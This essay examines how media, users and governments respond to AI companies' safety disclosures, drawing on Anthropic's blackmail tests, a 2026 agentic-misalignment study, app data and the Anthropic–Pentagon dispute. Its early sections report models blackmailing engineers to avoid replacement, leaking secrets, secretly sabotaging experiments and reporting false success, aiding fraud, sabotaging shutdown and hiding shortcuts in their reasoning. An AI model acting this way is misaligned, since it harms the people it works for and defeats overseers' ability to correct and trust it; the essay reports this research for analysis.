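The best-documented case of the press assigning blame began in May 2025, when Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card. The card included Anthropic's first broad assessment of whether a model had hidden goals, deceived its users or resisted control.

In one group of tests, Anthropic asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace it, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer cancelled the replacement. It made this threat in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing the model's values.

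The system card contained several qualifications. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model's only options were to blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When it had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Earlier Claude models had also chosen blackmail in a noticeable fraction of runs, though less often. Anthropic found such extreme behaviour rare and difficult to produce, and judged that its findings did not amount to a major new risk.

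The headlines were less qualified. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025), an article in Fortune, cites headlines stating that the model "will scheme", had "resorted to blackmail" and had the "ability to deceive". Anthropic also drew heavy criticism on social media over another test, in which the model reported its users' wrongdoing to the authorities. Some pointed out that such results made users distrust both the model and the company.

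Reporters found the blackmail story easy to tell because it had a threat, a victim and a secret. It also fitted their habit of writing about chatbots as if they acted for themselves. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* examined articles from 2022 to 2024 and found that 45.5% of those centred on language models presented the technology as an agent. ChatGPT appeared in 82.5% of these articles and Claude in 2.5%, so the blackmail story may have been the first thing some readers learned about Claude.

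### Sixteen models under the same threat

In June 2025 Anthropic published a comparison of 16 models from several companies. Each model played an email assistant called Alex at a fictional firm, and Anthropic ran each version of the test 100 times per model.

The version that received the most attention gave the model two reasons to misbehave. The model was instructed to serve American interests, then read emails showing that the firm was abandoning that goal and would replace it with a system that shared the firm's new outlook. A second version removed the conflict by giving the model no assigned goal and its replacement the same priorities. In a third, the model did not face replacement, but its goal still conflicted with the firm's, and it could leak military blueprints to a competitor.

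| Model | Company | Blackmail: conflict and replacement | Blackmail: replacement only | Leaking secrets: conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% | about 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 79% | 25% | 17% |
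| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Anthropic | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | about 0% | about 0% | 44% |

The 84% from May came from a test in which the replacement shared the model's values, so its nearest June equivalent is the replacement-only version, not the one that produced the figures of 96%, 95% and 80%. In the replacement-only version, the blackmail rates of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 differed by eight points, which could be chance with 100 runs each. GPT-4.1 hardly ever chose blackmail. So on the May test, Google's model would probably have led to much the same headline as Anthropic's, and OpenAI's model would not.

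How the companies rank also depends on the type of misconduct. GPT-4.1 leaked secrets in 99% of runs, compared with 57% for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's models differed about as much as the companies did, with blackmail rates from 1% to 86% when they faced only the threat of replacement. Readers who judged all of Anthropic's models by the headlines would have misjudged Claude Sonnet 4, which the company released with Opus 4.

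Anthropic ran this comparison shortly after a month of bad press, and had an interest in showing that its rivals' models also misbehaved. However, the design probably worked against its own models. Its researchers had repeatedly rewritten the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave, and did not do the same for other companies' models. They also published the code so that others could repeat the tests. The broad result is therefore fairly credible, but the exact ranking of the models is not, because tuning the prompts on Gemini might have changed it.

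### What the headlines got wrong, and what they got right

News reports that "Claude resorted to blackmail" accurately described the test but wrongly treated the behaviour as unique to one company. In May 2025 reporters could not have known that Gemini 2.5 Pro would behave similarly, because Anthropic had not yet published the comparison. They could still have written that nobody had reported running the same test on rival models. Without that sentence, readers were likely to assume that the other models had passed.

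This is an example of the disclosure penalty. Anthropic and Google had models with similar flaws, but Anthropic got the blame because it had tested for the flaw and published the result. There is no evidence that Google was hiding a result. It may have avoided blame because it never ran such a test.

The size of the penalty is less clear. Goldman describes distrust on social media, not lost sales. Claude featured in only 4% of AI coverage in 2025, so many people may never have seen the story.

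The press was right that the finding mattered, and ignoring it because the company was fictional would have been a worse mistake than running an alarming headline. Anthropic agreed that the scenario was contrived and that no such blackmail had occurred in real use, but its further tests made the result harder to dismiss. When its researchers told Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was being tested, it chose blackmail in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. These figures are only suggestive, because what a model writes about its reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision. In the main scenario, an explicit instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced blackmail from 96% of runs to 37%.

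### The 2026 follow-up

A year later, the most striking result concerned a Google model. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models from six companies in simulated workplaces. The researchers were from Anthropic, the start-up Theorem, the research programme MATS and the UK's AI Security Institute. They reported four kinds of failure: models secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled records to influence later decisions, and coached people to disclose confidential information. They also noted that Anthropic had since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

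In the sabotage scenario, an AI agent objected to an experiment that its human colleagues had decided to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. In one run, it replaced a key file with zeros, let the training finish and reported success. It admitted the change only when the project leader asked direct questions. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, secretly interfered once. The other ten models never secretly interfered in 200 runs, although most of them sometimes blocked or altered the experiment without permission and told the team.

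A reporter could easily have turned this into another blackmail story, with Google as the villain. Lynch and colleagues warned against ranking the models this way. Gemini's 11 cases of secret sabotage in 20 runs are consistent with a true rate of about 34% to 74%, while a model with no cases could still have a true rate of up to about 16%, so the difference is too large to attribute to chance. But the researchers had developed the scenario mainly by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and a different scenario might have led another model to sabotage. Remarks about possibly being in a test also appeared in 12 of Gemini's 20 runs, more than for any other model, which makes its behaviour harder to interpret.

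The same study reported fraud by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In one simulation, the model helped a company founder send investors a misleading notice and then removed the record of a $35,000 payment to the founder. In another run of the same scenario, it recognised the problem and refused to send the notice. An article based on either run alone would be accurate but would give a misleading impression of the model.

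### Late and missing system cards

Goldman worried that the backlash over Claude Opus 4 would make other companies less open, and mentioned two recent lapses. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its model card until weeks later, and an AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome". In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, arguing that the model did not need one because it was not a "frontier" model, meaning one of the most advanced.

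Both decisions came before the blackmail headlines, so the headlines cannot have caused them. The companies may have wanted to avoid similar bad publicity, but they could equally have been short of time or thought the documents unimportant. The two cases show that some companies disclosed little before May 2025. To show that the backlash made them disclose less, a researcher would need evidence that disclosure fell afterwards and that nothing else explains the drop better.

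Specialists criticized Google for publishing its model card late, while Anthropic's thorough model card led to alarming headlines. An executive who cared only about the next week's news might reasonably have preferred Google's position.

But a company does not always avoid bad coverage by staying silent about a flaw. Within days of the Claude headlines, the firm Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's model o3 had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, even after being explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. OpenAI had recently launched a public website about its safety tests, and Goldman said the finding swiftly countered that effort. If outside researchers are likely to find a flaw anyway, a company has less to lose by publishing it first.

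Goldman argued that companies should disclose more and the press should supply more context. Goldman quoted the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who pointed out that only the small minority of people trying to keep track of the technology need this information. A system card serves them well, but anyone can read it, and the details that help specialists most may also lead to the worst headlines.

### Disclosures that are harder to report

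Two disclosures from autumn 2026 had no dramatic story like that of the blackmail test. In October Google reported that it had accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the reasoning that a model writes down as it works. The model then mentioned its shortcuts less often, but took more of them without mentioning them. A headline would make either the training look successful or the model look dishonest, depending on which effect it reported. Other developers can learn from this that penalising what a model writes may teach it to conceal things, but an article needs several paragraphs to explain that.

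OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September, after a research model gained limited internet access. The case for blame is stronger here than it was with Claude, because the lapse happened in OpenAI's own systems and not in a staged test. But the pause was also costly safety work that outsiders could see, so the same facts could support credit. A reporter might instead treat the matter as a contest, as Axios did in an earlier story about the companies' safety measures, headlined "OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff".

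If coverage of these disclosures followed the pattern of May 2025, most articles would name the company that reported the problem without mentioning whether its rivals had checked for it. A researcher could easily test this by counting how many of the first 50 articles on each disclosure explain who discovered the problem and how many mention other companies. The blackmail case shows that the press can penalise a company for disclosing a problem, but one case is not enough to tell how often that happens.

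### Whether the warnings are marketing

Some people suspect that AI companies' safety warnings serve the companies' own interests, a view the Associated Press reported on in September 2026. A warning that a product is dangerous implies that it is powerful, which may appeal to investors and customers. The warning could also encourage rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

This suspicion falls most naturally on Anthropic. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) describes a Financial Times analysis of what the company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published that year. Five in every 1,000 words related to risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In the same months, Anthropic's share of news coverage reached four times its 2025 level. Publicity also helps Anthropic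 pursue the "race to the top" it hopes for. Michael Gerstenhaber, who led its AI platform products, told Goldman before the launch of Claude Opus 4 that the company wanted to put pressure on "all the labs".

The word count is weaker evidence than it appears because it includes discussion of regulation as well as warnings about AI. A company publicly disputing export controls with the government would use such words often even if it had no interest in frightening anyone.

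The warnings may also have hurt Anthropic. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using the company's latest models, and some technologists blamed Anthropic's own statements about the risks. They may be wrong about the cause, and even if they are right, the warnings could have been insincere marketing that backfired. Still, a company that wanted only attention and sales would have had little reason to disclose that its new product blackmailed people in a test.

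A warning can serve a company's interests and also be true, so it makes more sense to judge the warning than the motive. A general statement that AI may be catastrophic is easy to make, outsiders can't easily check it, and it flatters a company that presents itself as the responsible alternative. Anthropic's blackmail result was different because it described a fault in a named product, gave a rate, and came with code for the later tests, which other researchers could run to check for exaggeration.

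Treating every warning as marketing also weakens companies' incentive to test their models. One reader of the blackmail story may conclude that Claude is unusually dangerous, and another that Anthropic is boasting about how clever Claude is. Neither reader credits Anthropic for running the test, so a rival that sees the same coverage has little reason to run one.

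## What the public knows about AI companies and whether users act on it

Customers can reward a careful AI company only if they have heard of it, and in March 2026 about half of American voters had not heard of Anthropic. For *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) and the polling firm YouGov showed 2,187 registered voters a list of companies and asked which ones they knew. Of these voters, 96% said they knew Google, 74% OpenAI, 47% Anthropic, 42% DeepSeek and 15% xAI. Only 1.8% said they knew Moros, a company the researchers had made up, which means few were picking names at random.

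Even the 47% figure for Anthropic may be higher than usual, because the survey began two weeks after the company's dispute with the Pentagon became front-page news. Democrats were 20 percentage points more likely than Republicans to have heard of the company, and people with a postgraduate degree were 26 points more likely than those with no education beyond high school.

People often know a product but not its maker. Pink reports in *How the Consumer AI Landscape Is Shifting* that about 38% of Americans in a spring 2026 Morning Consult survey had heard of xAI's chatbot Grok. That is more than twice the share of voters who knew xAI. Someone who uses Grok every day may therefore not connect it with a news story about xAI's safety framework.

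People can also have heard of a company without having a view of it. Laughlin (2026), in *The AI Trust Report*, found that 73% of American adults had no opinion on whether to trust Anthropic, compared with 80% for xAI and 44% for OpenAI. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) describes a poll in which 1,087 adults spoke their answers into a microphone. When the pollsters asked for strong feelings about six AI companies, most people had little to say because they didn't know enough to tell the companies apart.

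In the media model of Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, companies benefit from safety only if enough users follow accurate reports. In one set of simulations, the threshold was about 31% of users. Only about 27% of adults had any opinion of Anthropic. That share is probably higher among people who pay for chatbots, and the 31% depends on made-up costs. Still, the comparison suggests that ignorance alone could keep the reward for safety small.

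### The public's order and the experts' order

The table compares Laughlin's figures on public trust with the expert grades in the AI Safety Index for the six companies that appear in both. The last column leaves out people with no opinion.

| Company (name in the survey) | Place in the Safety Index among the six | Trust it | Distrust it | Share trusting it, of those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
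| Anthropic | 1 | 17% | 9% | 65% |
| OpenAI | 2 | 32% | 23% | 58% |
| Google (Gemini) | 3 | 38% | 15% | 72% |
| Meta (Meta AI) | 4 | 38% | 30% | 56% |
| xAI | 5 | 9% | 11% | 45% |
| DeepSeek | 6 | 16% | 16% | 50% |

People with an opinion rank the six companies in an order fairly close to the experts' (rank correlation 0.77). Two random orderings of six companies would agree at least that well only about 5% of the time. Both groups put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google above Meta, and Meta above xAI and DeepSeek. They disagree mainly about Google, which the public trusts most and the experts rank third.

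The match is worse when all adults are counted. Subtracting the share who distrust each company from the share who trust it puts Anthropic below Google, OpenAI and Meta, and the correlation drops to 0.54. Few people distrust Anthropic, but it ranks low on this measure because it is not well known.

Some of Google's lead may come from name recognition. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June. Of those who had heard of Gemini but did not use it, 60% placed it among the three assistants they trusted most. The equivalent figure for Claude was 41%. This looks like a bias towards famous companies, although people might reasonably trust Google more if they think it has more to lose from a scandal.

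Survey answers also depend on whether the question names the product or the company. In Laughlin's data, Americans who trusted ChatGPT outnumbered those who distrusted it by 18 percentage points, but the margin was only 9 points for OpenAI, the company that makes it. OpenAI's safety practices cannot explain that difference.

### What a good reputation measures

The best-known reputation ranking gives Anthropic a much larger lead over OpenAI than the expert grades do. In the 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100, which covers the companies most on Americans' minds, Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th, Axios reported. The expert grades in the Safety Index also put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but only 0.38 points apart on a scale that runs to 4.

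One reason is that the poll asks only people who say they are familiar with a company, so the many Americans who had never heard of Anthropic could not lower its score. About 325 people rated each company, according to Axios's (2026) published methodology. The score combines trust and character with "business trajectory" and relevance, so a company could improve it by growing quickly.

The timing also helped Anthropic. Harris collected the ratings from 13 February to 3 March. On 15 February, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) made the dispute public, and by the end of the month it was one of the biggest stories in the country. The ranking therefore mixes opinions from before, during and after a dispute that made Anthropic look principled. Scores broken down by date would show how much the dispute added to Anthropic's rating, but nobody has published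 them.

Politics also affects these ratings. In 2024, Republicans rated OpenAI 1 point higher than Democrats did, and by 2026 the gap was 12 points. Anthropic's gap was 1 point. The Harris Poll links the broader partisan split over AI to Democrats' worries about jobs and concentrated power, and to the Trump administration's enthusiasm for AI. Republicans and Democrats were rating the same company, with the same tests and security, so most of OpenAI's 12-point gap must come from something other than knowledge of its safety work.

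In Zou's survey, 76% of Claude's users placed it among their three most trusted assistants, 35 points more than among non-users who had heard of it. For ChatGPT, the gap was 24 points. Of the 592 people who ranked both, 59% put Claude higher. Zou concludes that Claude earns trust through use, but acknowledges that people who already trusted it may have been more likely to try it. Either way, users' trust is weak evidence about the safety work at Anthropic that they can't see.

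### Four days in late February

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest case so far of customers acting on a company's public stand. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused because the company would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that his company had made its own deal with the Pentagon (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*).

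The table gives the app-data firm Sensor Tower's estimates of the reaction in the United States, from *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). Each percentage is a change from the day before.

| Day | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 27 February | downloads up 37%, daily users up 12% | downloads up 14% |
| Saturday 28 February | downloads up 51%, daily users up 5%, first place in Apple's US store | uninstalls up 295%, downloads down 13%, daily users down 13% |
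| Sunday 1 March | daily users up 8% | downloads down 5%, daily users down 5% |
| Monday 2 March | more downloads than ChatGPT | more than 5,000 one-star reviews |

The timing strongly suggests that the dispute had an effect. ChatGPT's downloads were still rising on Friday but fell on the first full day after OpenAI's deal, while its uninstalls jumped. Users also gave their reasons, spreading the slogan "Cancel ChatGPT" on Reddit and X and posting instructions for moving an account to Claude. An Instagram account called QuitGPT soon had nearly 80,000 followers, according to The Daily Upside's *Users Ghost ChatGPT for Claude as OpenAI Strikes Deal with Pentagon*.

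### How many people left

A rise of 295% means that almost four times as many people deleted the app on Saturday as on Friday, but Lee does not give the number of people. If 100 million Americans had the app and 50,000 deleted it on a normal day, 197,500 would have deleted it that Saturday, or about 0.2% of users. If only 5,000 deleted it on a normal day, the same rise would mean that about 0.02% of users deleted it that Saturday.

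A single day is also an unreliable basis for comparison, because an unusually quiet Friday would inflate Saturday's figure. Lee's four-day average is more useful. From 28 February to 3 March, daily uninstalls averaged three times their average for the previous 30 days. In the example, that would be an extra 100,000 people a day.

ChatGPT's daily users fell on Saturday, probably in part because fewer people work or study on weekends. Lee put daily users on Sunday only 2% below the previous week.

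Claude's percentages look large partly because its mobile audience was small, one-sixtieth the size of ChatGPT's. On Monday 2 March, Claude's daily users worldwide rose by 10% and ChatGPT's by 3%. If Claude had started with 1 million users and ChatGPT with 60 million, Claude would have gained 100,000 that day and ChatGPT 1.8 million. First place in an app store is also easy to misread because the chart mostly reflects recent downloads, so an app can lead it with a small fraction of its rival's users.

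### Other reasons for Claude's rise

Claude was rising in the app rankings before the Pentagon dispute peaked. It ranked 124th in Apple's US store on 28 January, according to Lee. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it was 42nd before Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which mocked OpenAI for putting adverts in ChatGPT, and that it then stayed in the top ten. If that is right, the advertisements account for most of the rise and the dispute for only the last few places. But Lee says that Claude jumped more than 20 places in the week after 22 February, which is impossible if it was already in the top ten. The two accounts may use different charts, and neither gives the daily ranks needed to tell how much the dispute contributed.

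Anthropic had also spent heavily on advertising. Sensor Tower's later report, *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), puts its spending in the first quarter of 2026 at nearly 13 times that of a year earlier (a rise of 1,184%). Anthropic had also made switching easier by releasing a tool that imported a user's saved history from other chatbots. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that several product launches had already made Claude popular with businesses.

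ChatGPT's share of the US market had already fallen from 80.9% in January 2025 to 52.9% in January 2026, according to figures from the research firm Apptopia in Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026). Most of that loss can't have been related to the Pentagon.

In Lee's data, US downloads of Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, rose by 9% on 28 February, against a usual daily rise of 2%. Some people angry with OpenAI may have been looking for any alternative, but Claude's much larger jump suggests that most of them wanted the company that had refused.

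### Whether the shift lasted

Huang reports that Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT for five days, from 1 to 5 March, and that ChatGPT has led every day since, though by a smaller margin than before. Anger at OpenAI took longer to fade, with ChatGPT's uninstalls peaking at roughly 200% above their average in the week of 9 to 15 March.

Claude kept many of its gains. In Pink's survey, the share of Americans actively using it rose from about 5% to 9% over four months, and the share among people earning more than $100,000 doubled to 17%. Huang puts Claude's share of the US market at nearly 14% in May, up from 4.4% a year earlier. These increases are substantial, but the figures don't separate the effects of the advertising, the new products and the dispute.

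ChatGPT's losses are harder to find. The measurement firm Comscore (2026) counted 18.9% more American desktop visitors to ChatGPT in March than in February, while visitors to AI chatbots as a whole rose by 21.3%. ChatGPT reached one billion monthly app users in May. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports that by September ChatGPT had a record 61 billion sessions in a month and about 81% of all sessions across six chatbots. A boycott may have slightly slowed ChatGPT's growth but did not stop it.

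Surveys of preference, however, show a larger gain for Gemini than for Claude. YouGov (2026) asked Americans who had recently used AI which tool they liked most. Between February and July, Gemini gained 6.8 percentage points, Claude gained 0.8, and ChatGPT lost 5.9. The dispute peaked at the very end of February, so a lasting rise in affection for Claude should have appeared in these figures, but it hardly did. Gemini's larger gain came without any refusal by Google.

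The two results are compatible if Claude attracted people who use several assistants. In June, 34% of the AI users in Zou's survey had used Claude in the past month, but only 7% relied on it for most of their tasks. For coding, it was the main assistant for 33%. This suggests that many people use Claude because it is good at a particular job. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) also links OpenAI's missed sales targets to Anthropic's gains in coding and among businesses.

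A better estimate of the dispute's effect would compare places or groups that followed the story with those that did not. If Claude grew just as fast in countries where newspapers barely covered the dispute, the refusal would explain little of its growth.

### What users rewarded

Users rewarded Anthropic's public refusal, which was about as visible as safety work can be and which anyone could understand from a headline. The refusal was also more convincing than a promise because it was costly to Anthropic, whose Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million.

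It is less clear whether the credit was accurate. Altman said OpenAI's contract contained the same core limits Anthropic wanted, covering domestic surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. If so, users punished OpenAI for similar terms, but if its limits were weaker in practice, the users were right. Most of them deleted the app before anyone could have compared the two sets of terms in detail.

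Anthropic's other conduct that week seems to have made no difference to users. Claude reached first place four days after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. There may be good arguments for that decision, but someone choosing a chatbot by how carefully its maker tests dangerous models would at least have wanted to know about it, and there is no sign in the app data that many users did.

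If Anthropic had also secretly halved its testing staff that week, its downloads would have risen just as much. The money went to the company that the expert graders rank highest, but not because of the work they had graded. The episode therefore gave AI companies a reason to publicly refuse unpopular military work, but almost no reason to test their models better.

Some users may have left ChatGPT mainly as a political protest, without thinking about safety at all. Trump had called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company", and Axios found people who said they left partly because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had donated $25 million to a pro-Trump political committee. Slingshot Strategies did find praise for Anthropic's refusal across party lines, but its pollsters described the refusal before asking for a reaction, so the poll doesn't measure how many people already knew about it.

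The size of the reward is also uncertain. Lee estimates that Claude's in-app subscription revenue rose 28% on Friday and another 25% on Saturday, again without giving a base. Bringing in $200 million would take about 830,000 new subscribers paying $20 a month for a year. Anthropic may have gained that many in 2026, but nobody has shown how many came because of the refusal.

### Grok after the image scandal

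In January 2026, governments around the world condemned Grok over its sexualised images of real people (Chan, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*). The failure was easy to see and to blame on one company, so if users punish unsafe companies, Grok should have lost users.

Grok instead gained users as the scandal grew, climbing from 44th place in Apple's store on the day after Christmas to 4th, according to Sherwood News. Reuters cites Apptopia figures showing that Grok's share of the US market rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January. Kantrowitz (2026) uses a slightly different measure, on which Grok had 15.2%. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz, whose newsletter first reported Apptopia's data, noted that downloads surged just as the news broke.

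An analyst at the research firm Emarketer told Reuters that the biggest cause was probably promotion on X, the social network that Elon Musk also owns. That explains a year of growth better than it explains a rise of 40 places in about two weeks. The scandal publicized Grok, and some people presumably downloaded it to make such images. X had restricted image-making on its own site to paying users but had left the separate Grok app largely unrestricted, so the restriction may have sent people to the app.

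Grok's downloads fell later, from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, according to Social Media Today, which links the fall to X's restrictions on the image tools. Aaj News' *Elon Musk’s Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026) reports that Grok dropped from second to fifth among the world's chatbot apps by daily users over the same months. Apptopia reports that US downloads rose 29% in the first quarter, but that quarter includes the January peak.

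Usage rose while the images were easy to produce and fell after xAI made that harder. Delayed disgust or stronger competition could explain the decline. But if xAI's managers looked only at downloads, they would conclude that the missing safeguard had attracted customers and that adding one had driven them away, which would discourage them from investing in safeguards.

Laughlin found that net trust in xAI fell by 5.5 points in the year to April, the largest fall among ten leading AI brands. Of the Americans who had heard of xAI, 37% distrusted it, which made it the fifth most distrusted of about 3,200 brands. In the Slingshot poll, 34% responded to a description of the scandal with outrage or disgust, while 13% had never heard of the scandal. Many people's view of Grok depended mainly on how they felt about Musk.

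So the blame hurt the company's reputation but barely reduced its user numbers, at least at first. One explanation is that the people harmed were not the people choosing the product. A user who wants a fake nude picture of a classmate gets one, and the classmate has no subscription to cancel. Consumers have a much stronger reason to leave a chatbot that leaks their own messages.

User numbers also overstate what xAI gained. Fortune (2026) reported in June that only 1.6% of Grok's 117 million monthly users paid for it, compared with roughly 5% for ChatGPT in 2025. In Pink's survey, active use of Grok rose slightly among American adults as a whole but fell from about 17% to 11% among those earning more than $100,000, who are the most likely to pay. These high earners may have been reacting to the scandal, but they were also using ChatGPT less, so a general move towards Claude and Gemini is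 another possible cause.

### Whether people will pay for safer AI

Experiments can test whether people value safety even when there has been no scandal. Zou asked each participant to choose six times between two imaginary subscription plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans varied randomly in price and in how they treated the user's conversations. Zou could then estimate what each feature was worth to participants by comparing its effect on their choices with the effect of an extra dollar in price.

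People would pay $11.20 a month to stop human reviewers reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. For highly sensitive tasks, they would pay $15.24 to avoid human review. These amounts are large next to a typical subscription, but they come from hypothetical choices. Zou also left out the cases in which people rejected both plans, which probably removed some of the people least willing to pay.

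More than 80% of Zou's participants said they were concerned about how companies used their conversations, yet only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on what they typed. Knowing the answer predicted protective steps, such as deleting a chat history, better than being worried did. If this relationship is causal, telling people what companies do could change behaviour more than alarming them would.

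*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) describes an experiment in which people bid for a label guaranteeing that an AI service would not leak their data. The average bid was close to the label's theoretical value, and people who used the personalised service bid more than theory predicted. The paper notes that a perfect guarantee may be unusually persuasive, since no real label could rule out a leak. A safety grade offers much less certainty than a perfect guarantee.

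*Demand for Conversational AI*, by Ash, Capozza and Galletta, also found that privacy affected demand, in an experiment with 1,989 Americans. Making a chatbot free sharply raised interest for most uses. A company that charges extra to cover safety work will usually compete with a free product.

All three experiments concern privacy, which protects the person who pays. None tested what people would give up to make a chatbot less likely to help a stranger build a weapon or to escape its maker's control. Americans say they care about such risks. In a survey of nearly 52,000 people that Anthropic (2026) commissioned in late 2025, 44% put "prioritizing safety over growth" among the three best ways to make AI benefit humanity. But respondents gave up nothing by choosing that answer, and Anthropic has an interest in the result.

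A researcher could find out by adding to Zou's imaginary plans a feature such as an outside audit of the company's defences against theft and misuse, and varying it at random along with the price. Ideally, half of the participants would read a description of the audit. If only those who read it would pay for the audit, the weak demand for hidden safety work would be largely a problem of information. If neither group would pay, better public information would not be enough to make customers reward that work.

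## How governments reward and punish safety choices

Customers seldom reward safety work they can't see, but a government can require companies to show it. Governments also choose which companies get their contracts, and they can pass laws requiring all companies to adopt one company's good practice. They can publicly praise a company or call it dangerous, which may influence buyers outside government.

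As a customer, the US government gave Anthropic a good deal of credit in 2024 and 2025. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon cleared the company for classified work after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The vetting probably covered some safety work that the public couldn't see.

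Less than eight months after making the award, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier whose product could endanger national security. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

### What the two sides wanted

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction on military use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the Northern District of California, Amodei argued in emails that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that in surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also thought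 that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. The first two reasons concern how the model behaves, and the third is a political judgement.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (whose department now calls itself the Department of War) gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. He threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, or else to use a law that would treat it as essential to national security and force it to comply. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, after President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. On 3 March, the department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

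The announcements affected more than military sales. Over 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that it could lose "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue if all the measures stood. That would be at least ten times the maximum value of the Pentagon agreement, so most of the feared loss would come from the government's influence on other buyers.

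Anthropic had an interest in a high estimate of the financial harm. On 26 March, a court suspended the measures under one of the two laws. In April, the appeals court hearing the challenge under the other law called the financial harm "relatively contained", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Why a supplier's control might be a risk

The Pentagon argued that a supplier with power over a model's behaviour could make it fail when soldiers need it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memorandum behind the designation, warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation.

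Two incidents made this fear more concrete. Claude had refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who were using the ordinary commercial version. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Media reports in the court record linked this to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

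Anthropic's answer was largely technical. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic can't change it, switch it off or see what users type. The two disputed bans were only contract terms, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies also test each new model before approving it. Anthropic had resolved the disease agency's problem, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the military operation.

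These facts largely rule out sabotage by Anthropic of a model already in use. They are less reassuring about later models, because Anthropic trains each replacement and testers might miss a change in its behaviour, but the same is true of any AI supplier. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its remaining objection was that it could not trust Anthropic.

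### Opposite rulings in California and Washington

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, which reached opposite results within a month.

| | California, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | A defence procurement law that began in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its use |
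| Why the Pentagon acted, in the court's view | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | The judge set the designation aside | Two of the three judges upheld the designation |

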